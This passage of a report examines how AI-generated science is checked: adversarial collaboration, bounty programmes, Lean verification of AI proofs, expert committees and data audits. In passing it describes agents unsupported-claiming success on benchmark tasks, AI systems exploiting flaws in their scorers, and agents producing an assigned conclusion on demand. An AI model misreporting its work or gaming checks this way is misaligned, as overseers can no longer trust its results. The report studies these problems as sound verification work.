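The project taught its teams to ask each other precise questions and to disagree politely. But team members also shared news and encouraged each other to keep forecasts up to date, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these activities from the effect of criticism. Everyone on a team wanted the forecast to be right, whereas a red team may only want to win the argument.

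### Adversarial collaboration

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as a process in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Each side states what it expects, and the two agree on a study or analysis for which their predictions differ. They often use a neutral referee, and they publish the result together whichever side it favours.

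A dispute about money and happiness shows how this can work. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising once they earned about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such ceiling. Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-analysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as the referee. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Each side had been partly right, which they might never have learned if one had just attacked the other.

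In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), researchers with rival views tested three hypotheses about political ideology and people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence. They ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 people in total, and found that the answer varied with the question asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried the method on a dispute that no experiment can settle soon. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Half were sceptics and half were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Outside events explain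 part of this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock. The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of these would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower this person's estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. If the person is consistent, the average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, must equal the original 25%, and it does.

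One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer would, on average, reduce the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other.

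The project had only 11 people on each side, so its results are weak evidence about experts in general. The concerned participants also spent a median of 31 hours on it, compared with 80 for the sceptics, and were recruited through staff at the project's funder and the wider effective altruism community. Most AI-generated findings should be easier to settle. For example, supporters and critics of the walking study could agree on a trial that randomly assigns early walking, and on how large a difference between the groups would support the study's finding.

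### The Red Team Challenge and ERROR

Scientists have also tried paying critics. In 2020 the psychologist Daniël Lakens ran the Red Team Challenge with Nicholas Coles, Ruben Arslan and Leo Tiokhin. Tiokhin and Lakens (2020) explain in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* that they wanted critics to find problems before publication, because papers in even the most prestigious journals sometimes pass peer review and then attract serious criticism within days.

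Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reported that the project recruited five people from different backgrounds to examine a study by Coles before he submitted it to a journal. The serious problems they found earned money for charity, and Arslan was the arbiter. The team raised 107 issues, some major and some nitpicking. The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the major problems ordinary referees would have caught.

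Arslan and the psychologists Malte Elson and Ian Hussey then built a larger programme for published papers. ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) started in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs from a fund at the University of Bern and a plan to review 100 papers in four years. It selects influential papers, at first in psychology, and asks the authors for permission and for their data and code. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* sets out the payments:

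| Who is paid | For what | Amount in Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking a paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Errors found, with more for serious ones | Bonus, up to a maximum of 2,500 |
| Author | Answering questions and sharing data | 250 |
| Author | A review that finds only minor errors or none | A further 250 |

The programme has moved slowly. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review for only 17. Elson reported in *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that four reviews were out. At an even pace, the programme would have produced about 35 by then. Authors who agree are probably more confident in their work than those who refuse, so even a hundred reviews would not give a reliable error rate for psychology.

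One of the four reviews found a major error in a 2018 paper that linked police killings of Black people in the United States to the implicit prejudices and stereotypes of local white residents. Its authors had tried to adjust for the number of Black people living in each area, but did so incorrectly. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* explains that in a better model, the link with racial prejudice was no longer significant, while the link with stereotypes about weapons still was. The programme concluded that the authors should seek a correction.

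The first review, of a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, shows how limited a check can be even when the author cooperates. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University looked at a tenth of the earlier studies Wessel had summarised and found some miscopied values. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Wessel's trainees then re-checked every study, found more mistakes and made some new ones. None of the errors Poldrack reported affected the paper's results. Poldrack checked whether Wessel had done the work correctly, and deliberately left aside questions of design and interpretation.

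### The falsification-first standard

ERROR's pace of four reviews in 17 months would be far too slow for AI-generated data analyses. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that AI systems do some of the attacking. Their "falsification-first" standard applies to claims that people make without a new experiment and with the help of AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. A result would count as complete only if it came with the best available attempt to prove it wrong.

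Under the standard, the agent that produced an analysis would also list other explanations and run tests that the claim should fail if it came from confounding (a hidden common cause, like fitness in the walking study), a biased sample, bad measurement or an arbitrary choice of method. Journals would require data and working code, and would encourage referees to use an agent to attack the main claim. Readers would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

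Fa and Culjak argue that scientists skipped such checks in the past mainly because they took too long. An agent that can produce an analysis in very little time can also try to refute it in very little time, so authors have less excuse for leaving these checks out.

To show how easily agents can support an assigned conclusion, researchers gave two agents the same American health survey. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood were less depressed, and Agent B had to find no link. Both succeeded. For every extra 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, Agent A reported a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. Agent B's result, converted to the same units, was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

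The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Agent A's estimate lies inside Agent B's interval, so Agent B's less precise result did not rule out the effect that Agent A found. The effect is also tiny on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

The agents' instructions also matter. Agent B had to ignore the survey's sampling design in its main model and adjust for little more than age and sex, while Agent A had to use the design and adjust for income, education, weight and more. Most epidemiologists would probably prefer Agent A's main analysis. So the demonstration also shows the risk of careless red teams, because an agent trying to make a finding disappear can do so by choosing a weak enough analysis.

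Sharing the code does not fix a bad test. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a setting at once and credits the improvement to its new method. Other people can reproduce the improvement and still not know what caused it.

Statistics can deal with one part of the problem, which is that an agent can keep running tests until one comes out well by luck. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), by Kexin Huang and colleagues, introduces a system called POPPER that designs a series of tests for a claim and combines the results. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 if there is no real effect. One standard conversion is:

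*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and two such results multiply to 25. If each test is valid and the system accepts a claim only when the product reaches 20, it will accept at most 5% of false claims, however many tests it runs. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER matched PhD-level bioinformaticians at validating hypotheses, in much less time.

The 5% limit accounts for chance but not confounding. In the hospital data, early walkers would probably have fewer infections, need fewer painkillers and go home sooner because they were fitter to begin with. Each test would strengthen the case for walking, and the product would soon pass 20. POPPER also uses only existing databases, and Fa and Culjak want the approach extended to new experiments.

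This exposes a weakness in their cost argument. They say that further analysis of the same data usually adds plausible explanations, and that only experiments reliably eliminate them. If so, the refutations that cost almost nothing are less useful than those that need a laboratory or a trial. I think they are too pessimistic about analysis. Comparing equally fit patients would cost very little and could refute the walking claim in an afternoon.

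The standard also leaves much of the attack to the agent that made the claim, although referees would use agents too. For AI safety research, Navaie instead proposes independent, hostile replication. An agent's attack on its own work is a reasonable entry requirement for a paper, but it can't replace a separate team, because an agent that missed fitness during the analysis may miss it again during the attack.

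### Whether paid critics report trivial or false faults

People who earn money by finding faults have a reason to report faults that are trivial or do not exist. Software companies have had this problem with bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. The booking-software company MakePlans ended its programme because of low-quality submissions, including AI-generated ones. MakePlans' *Bug bounty* adds that reporters often did not understand their own findings, and that dealing with the submissions took time away from real security problems.

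The usual approach is to pay critics more for finding serious faults. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan lists rewards for finding errors in his own papers. A typo earns a beer, a coding error that changes a number in the manuscript earns €50, and one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract earns €400. He pays once per type of error, so a critic can't collect 30 times for one repeated mistake.

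Raising the top rewards seems to attract better reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) examines Google's programme, which raised its rewards in July 2024, with the largest increases for the most serious flaws. Google then received more high-value bugs from both experienced and new researchers. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed.

Graded pay discourages trivial reports, but it can encourage false ones. Under Arslan's prices, a critic with a 5% chance of being right about a €400 error can expect €20 from reporting it, and someone else has to check the report. A referee can refuse to pay for bad reports but still has to read them. The problem is worst when anyone can submit. ERROR and the Red Team Challenge chose their critics, and a programme can decline to rehire a person who wastes its time. An adversarial replication team would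 work the same way, so a flood of reports like the one at MakePlans is unlikely.

Gelman's readers also worried that authors might plant mistakes and split the bounty with a friend. The organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose reviewers, and that few people would damage an influential paper for a few thousand francs.

A referee also has to decide how serious a fault is, because a count alone means little. Audit Clinical Evidence, a newer project that examines published medical trials, found 139 "research integrity violations" in its first two audits. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes the project, and the project's website reports that 26 clinical guidelines had cited the flawed trials. A doctor who uses those guidelines needs to know whether any of the 139 violations changes a treatment.

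In ERROR, a supervisor evaluates the reviewer's report, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The supervisor is not perfectly neutral, because they work for a programme that has to persuade funders that errors are common. Three of the first four reviews found no major error, which is mildly reassuring. A better test would give critics a mix of sound and flawed studies without saying which were which, and count the false alarms. Neither ERROR nor the Red Team Challenge has published such a test.

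Authors need a chance to reply because a critic can misread the work. ERROR publishes any response from the authors beside the report and the verdict. It also requires their permission before a review starts. That would be a bad rule for AI-generated findings, since a company could refuse to have its weakest results checked. A funder could give the company a fixed time to respond and then publish whether it responded.

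## How outside experts check proofs written by AI

If every step of a proof follows from the steps before it, the theorem is true, whereas a critic of the walking study can always suggest another reason why early walkers go home sooner. A computer can check the steps of a proof once someone has written them in Lean. The experts who examined AI-written proofs in late 2026 still had weeks of work to do, mostly on matters that Lean does not check.

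### What Lean establishes

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules of logic. An accepted proof shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, the few assumptions Lean uses without proof, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

People still have to compare the statement with the theorem in the paper, and find out whether the author has credited earlier work. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post of 12 November on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

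1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Computers can do nearly all the work for the last three, but matching the statements requires a person who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

### Whether the code states the right theorem

The post's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version in which, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Many readers would still accept it, and it compiles because it is well formed.

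This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to fix the problem by requiring *a* to be positive, but typed "*a* < 0" instead of "*a* > 0". No natural number is below zero, so the theorem would cover no numbers, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

A mathematician who knows Lean would catch either mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has definitions that human experts have checked, but it does not yet cover every field. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, the formal statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib.

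The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that a reader would have to check, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. The writer of a post about the proof had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

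According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The Fermat example shows why. A wrong definition of one sporadic group would probably leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false and a proof impossible. But a successful proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as a list that includes too much.

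### Whether the code compiles

When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked an outside expert to look at the 13 million lines of code. The expert put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The computer soon ran out of memory. The expert told Anthropic that they could not give a verdict until the code compiled, so Anthropic gave them temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it did compile.

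Anyone may run Lean's checker, but a proof of this size needs a computer that few mathematicians have. The author had to borrow one from Anthropic, the company that had produced the proof. Nothing suggests that Anthropic interfered, but a company could in principle tamper with a machine it controls, which is one reason for a replication team to have its own.

### Axioms and kernels

Lean users can add axioms. Someone who adds Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom can then prove it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. This is easy to catch by running the Lean command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean relies on the same three standard axioms.

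The kernel might also have a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a proof of something false. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of one in August 2026. The Xena Project notes that some people distrust Lean because of this risk, and because AI systems sometimes exploit flaws in whatever is used to score them. A second kernel written independently by other programmers is unlikely to have the same bug. Checking a proof with one is like having a second laboratory repeat an experiment, except that it takes very little effort.

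Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a tool called Comparator that combines several of these checks. Comparator takes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement and a second file containing the AI system's solution. It checks that the solution proves the stated theorem and uses only permitted axioms, and it can also run a second kernel, nanoda. The result is reliable only if the challenge file states the theorem correctly. OpenAI's release included its own folder of challenge files, so an outside team would need to check those files or write its own.

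Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the website's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, and none of the problems it found made a theorem false. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems used a standard axiom that the pages had left off their axiom lists. In one case, the list had changed between two versions of Lean although nobody had edited the file.

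The wording on the pages was less reliable, with thirteen statements claiming more than the files proved. The sample is small and the site was checking its own work, but the result is a useful warning because a reader who checked only whether the kernels accepted the proofs would have found nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 manuscripts on its 372 problems. By 12 November, more than a month later, nobody had run the Xena Project's tests on them systematically. The post's author had no reason to think any of the manuscripts would fail.

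About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The post counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 rather than the conjecture, though the post calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself.

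Many readers will take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean has checked the result in the title, but for about one theorem in eight, it has not. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and the author's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete.

The papers without Lean code need a human reader. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release, because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. The error undermined an argument and a construction that two other papers depended on. None of the three manuscripts had Lean code.

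Three of the roughly 400 papers without code have been withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it is a minimum, because many of the papers may not have had a careful reader yet. The way OpenAI produced the release is a reason to expect more errors. According to *Open No More* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, the AI system solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have left more than 3,300 unsolved.

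The system's failures on other problems do not matter for a proof that Lean has checked. A data analysis becomes less convincing if the analyst tried 300 others first, but a valid proof stays valid however many other problems its author failed to solve. The failures matter a great deal for proofs that Lean has not checked. If the system had written a convincing but wrong proof for just 1% of the problems it could not solve, the release would contain about 33 false results. Nobody has measured the true rate, and OpenAI's own screening may have kept it far lower.

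### A wrong proof in First Proof

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 gives some idea of how well such screening works. Mathematicians from Stanford, Columbia, EPFL and elsewhere set ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. Anthropic (2026) called it the kind of test the field needs, because the problems came from mathematicians' current work and the answers could not have been in any AI system's training data.

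OpenAI gave the problems to an internal model that it was still training. After consulting specialists, it said that six of the ten solutions were probably correct. After the problems' authors published their comments and other mathematicians examined the solutions, OpenAI accepted that its answer to the second problem was wrong, which left five.

One error in six proofs is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI's newer models are much stronger. But the case shows that a company can consult experts in good faith and still be confident in a wrong proof. The people who found the fault had an unusual advantage, because the problem's author already knew a correct solution and could see where an argument was likely to go wrong. For most of the 722 papers, nobody has a solution to compare with.

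### Correct proofs that few people can follow

Experts in the relevant field are the obvious people to read these proofs. Few are better prepared to read one about quantum parallel repetition than Henry Yuen of Columbia University, who spent a couple of years of graduate school on the problem. It concerns how quickly the chance of winning every round falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many rounds of a game at once. After OpenAI released a result on it, Yuen (2026) described his amazement and "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, where he also counts his own work on the problem among his proudest.

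Even readers like Yuen may struggle with AI systems' writing. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) reports that most, and perhaps all, of the papers in OpenAI's October release were hard to read even for experts. Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a clearer version of one, a proof of the unique games conjecture in computer science, and got it. The post raises the question of why OpenAI had not done the same. A rewrite helps only if it is faithful to the original proof, which someone also has to check.

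The same post mentions a paper in which Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen argue that a Lean formalisation does not correspond to the proof in words. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if Lean checked a completely different argument. But a mathematician who learns the method from the proof in words and uses it on another problem is relying on an argument that Lean may never have checked.

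The blog predicts that people will eventually understand the proofs, fix them where necessary and write them up well, and that each step will take time. Some money is now available for this work. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) described OpenAI's part as a response to mathematicians' anger.

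OpenAI is contributing $5 million of the $15 million total, and the rest comes from Anthropic and the foundation itself. EconoTimes reports that the total is a mix of money and resources, and that the announcements do not give separate amounts for Anthropic and the foundation. The foundation will choose whom to support through a proposal process, and the money can pay for workshops, conferences and other activities. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the supported researchers access to AI tools and computing. This should get more people reading the proofs, but it does not set up a permanent team to look for errors in them.

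### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and explains a new way of releasing them. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand each result. The shepherds recommended three different release strategies.

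The physics result concerned Yang–Mills theories, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954, according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026). Physicists use them to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's model produced a proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which includes the particles that carry the force but not quarks. The company also claimed results about quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks, and about extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

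The committee members were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chair, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Millennium Prizes, which are million-dollar awards for famous problems, so he was well placed to judge whether OpenAI had solved the intended problem. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in California, where Gross works, describes the group's task as interpreting an AI result.

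OpenAI had brought the committee a claim it neither expected nor asked for, and the members decided to check the material before giving it to anyone else. The committee's second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reported on 3 November that the work was going well. The members were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the explanation in words. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week, promised a day's notice of any release, and attached a list of their rules and procedures.

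OpenAI announced a proof that other physicists could not read. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, titled his post about the announcement on his blog Not Even Wrong "Secret Unified Physics Slop". He later called the affair a publicity stunt. Antipov (2026) wrote in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, a Russian news report of 12 November, that nobody could fully understand the proof.

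The committee published the Lean code later in November, together with a validation and an assessment. In the committee's fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that the formal theorem OpenAI had supplied for judging its claim was at first slightly too weak, because a construction could have satisfied it without being Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

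A simpler example shows how a valid proof can fall short in this way. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose a company announces that it has found an odd perfect number, but its formal theorem requires only that a perfect number exists. The kernel would accept a proof that uses 6. A stronger test would also require the number to be odd. If the company had really found an odd perfect number, the same number would pass this test. OpenAI's construction passed in much the same way.

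The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, and someone outside the field would probably miss it too.

Douglas and colleagues used these findings to defend the delay. They argued that when a company leaves publication to a group like theirs, it should hold the material for a short, fixed period, then release it with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compared this to the preprint server arXiv, which holds new papers for a few days while moderators look at them. They also wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not only to OpenAI.

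But they accepted that a group should not set the policy it applies, and called for an open discussion among physicists, preferably run by a professional society. Until then, they would not delay any release. On the same day, they published all the remaining material OpenAI had given them, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew about.

Within hours, a critic quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon called OpenAI's description of one part "simply fraudulent". OpenAI had described this part as proving that a unified completion of the Standard Model exists. The critic said the construction had nothing to do with the Standard Model because it had no Higgs field, the part of that model that gives many particles their mass.

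The committee never used a word nearly as strong as "fraudulent", and it had not yet assessed this part. But the complaint about the Higgs field is specific, and other physicists can check it against the published files, which they could not do while the committee kept the material private.

The committee's case for a check before release is sound but incomplete. A reader who had downloaded the Lean code in October, run the kernel and seen it accept the proof could easily have thought the matter was settled. But the delay applied only to the proof, not to OpenAI's announcement. The company got its headlines on 26 October, weeks before outsiders could see whether it deserved them. The delay would be easier to defend if the company also had to stay silent until the proof was released.

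The committee's role was also milder than that of an adversarial replication team, since OpenAI had asked for shepherds rather than critics. But it replaced the company's test with a harder one, which is one of the most useful things an adversarial team could have done. It has also offered to look at other researchers' work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions, but it does not promise to review them all.

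### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI published the computer-science result openly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in which a computer must decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its *n* variables to true or false. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant *c* greater than zero, so better methods could reduce the exponent but never below *cn*.

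Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of about

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

multiplied by a constant. The fraction (log log *n*) / √(log *n*) approaches zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*, and the hypothesis is false. The Lean proof has a slightly weaker bound than the paper. This is another mismatch between the code and the words, but a harmless one, because any bound whose exponent grows more slowly than *n* is enough to refute the hypothesis.

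The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, it equals 1 when *n* is 65,536, so the formula gives no improvement on trying every combination. It falls to one half only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The result matters to theorists because they had used the hypothesis, which is now known to be false, to show that many other problems are hard. One of these is finding cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other.

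Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to verify and study the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had introduced the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the three told fellow theorists that OpenAI had informed them of a claimed refutation and that their names might appear in connection with it. They also gave their perspective and invited colleagues to take part.

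More papers appeared before experts had reached a verdict. By 28 October, two days after the announcement, Anthropic had released its own paper refuting the hypothesis, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. The Computational Complexity post, written that day, recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's version. The post's author had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

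These rewritten proofs are better evidence of correctness than a referee's approval would have been, because someone who writes a simpler version has to understand why the argument works and would probably find any serious gap. In that respect, rewriting a proof resembles a replication in which the second team designs its own test.

Open release does not necessarily work better than a committee. The complexity theory claim was easy to state, and the field has many researchers who could start on the proof the same day. In the Yang–Mills case, the experts had to work out what a formal theorem would need to contain to count as Yang–Mills theory. Releasing the files publicly might have brought in more people to help with that, but it would also have let OpenAI's weaker test circulate without a warning.

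### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

When a result might help someone break encryption, publishing it immediately can be dangerous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of 21 cryptographers and computer scientists serving in a personal capacity, advises on how to disclose a break in a security system, communicate with the people affected and plan for recovery. Ryan Williams belongs to both this group and the one studying the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which suggests that few people are qualified for such work.

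On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several members of the group a collection of results about lattice cryptography, a leading type of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The group published its assessment on 30 November, the same day Anthropic's results came out. Unlike in the Yang–Mills case, the public heard about the claim and the experts' opinion of it at the same time.

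The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems about structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. Two standards from the US agency NIST, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on such lattices. A headline could accurately have said that Anthropic's AI had found an attack on the family of problems behind the new encryption standards, but many readers would have concluded that the standards were broken.

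CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For a fixed number of components, the attack takes about *n* to the power of a constant times log *n* steps, where *n* is the size of each component. This grows much more slowly than an exponential, so making the components larger would add less security than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more components.

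The formula alone can make the attack look far more practical than it is. For *n* = 256, the logarithm to base 2 is 8, and 256⁸ is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion steps, which would be few enough to cause worry. But the formula leaves out large factors, some of which depend on the number of components. With help from AI models, the group estimated how much computation the attack would actually take, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a number with 302 digits) would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation than the new one, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

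The proof was valid, but it did not settle whether people needed to change anything, which was the question most of them cared about. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems in use today with far fewer resources. It also advised choosing the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. The group expects the attack to improve soon, but does not yet know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

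Part of the assessment relies on Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. The group treated the statement and these results as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

A proof can show that an attack exists, and anyone can check it. A report that a company looked for an attack and found none is only as informative as the search was thorough. The failure of Anthropic's system to break unstructured lattices is reassuring if it spent months trying, but very weak evidence of their security if it spent an afternoon. The group therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which cryptographic systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each.

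## How AI-generated laboratory and data findings are checked

Lean can check a proof because the code contains everything the proof depends on. The walking study depends on events in a hospital, such as whether a nurse wrote down the right time when a patient first stood up. A computer can confirm that the 1.5-day gap follows from the dataset, but not that the dataset describes what happened on the ward. The evidence for a laboratory finding may be a physical sample, such as a powder or a dish of infected bacteria.

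A team therefore has to check five things, and each check needs different access.

| Check | What the team asks | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the records describe what happened? | Raw data and the code that processed them |
| Analysis | Does the result follow, and how many others did the system try? | Analysis code, agent logs, number of failed attempts |
| Physical result | Does the effect appear when someone else measures it? | Samples, materials, instrument files, number of failed attempts |
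| Novelty | Did anyone know this already? | Prompts, records of literature searches, sometimes training data |
| Interpretation | Does the result mean what the announcement claims? | All of the above, and often a new experiment |

### Checking the data

In the walking study, the AI system might have taken the walking times from nurses' written notes and guessed where a note was unclear. The finished dataset would look complete either way, so a team would need the original notes to check it. The team could pick 100 patients at random and compare their walking times in the dataset with the notes. If it found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 3%.

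In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) describes how the computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes between two kinds of AI mistake. If an AI system suggests a drug that does not work, an experiment will probably expose the mistake, but if the system fills in missing measurements, its mistakes become part of the evidence. Burger worries most about real data that an AI tool has distorted somewhere in a long chain of processing, because the researcher may never notice.

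Some AI tools give confidence scores that can warn users of errors. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes, reported that it can invent structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, but that low confidence scores can alert users when this happens. A replication team should ask for such scores along with the raw instrument files.

### Checking the analysis

A replication team has to check that an AI agent actually ran an analysis before checking whether the analysis is right. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research* (Chen, 2025) tested an agent on eight benchmark tasks, with written instructions as the only safeguard to keep its claims honest. The agent claimed success on all eight, but a program that checked for a finished run and the required files behind each claim could not verify any of the claims.

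Chen's remedy, EviBound, requires the agent to state before a run what evidence would count as success, and a program checks for that evidence afterwards. With both steps, seven of eight tasks passed and EviBound blocked the eighth. With only the later check, two of the eight claims failed verification.

Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often agents make unsupported claims, and a claim with no record behind it could still be true. EviBound also cannot detect a poor analysis, so an agent could pass its checks with a version of the walking study that ignores how fit the patients were. But looking for the files takes very little effort, so a team can reasonably do that first.

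### Selective reporting by machine

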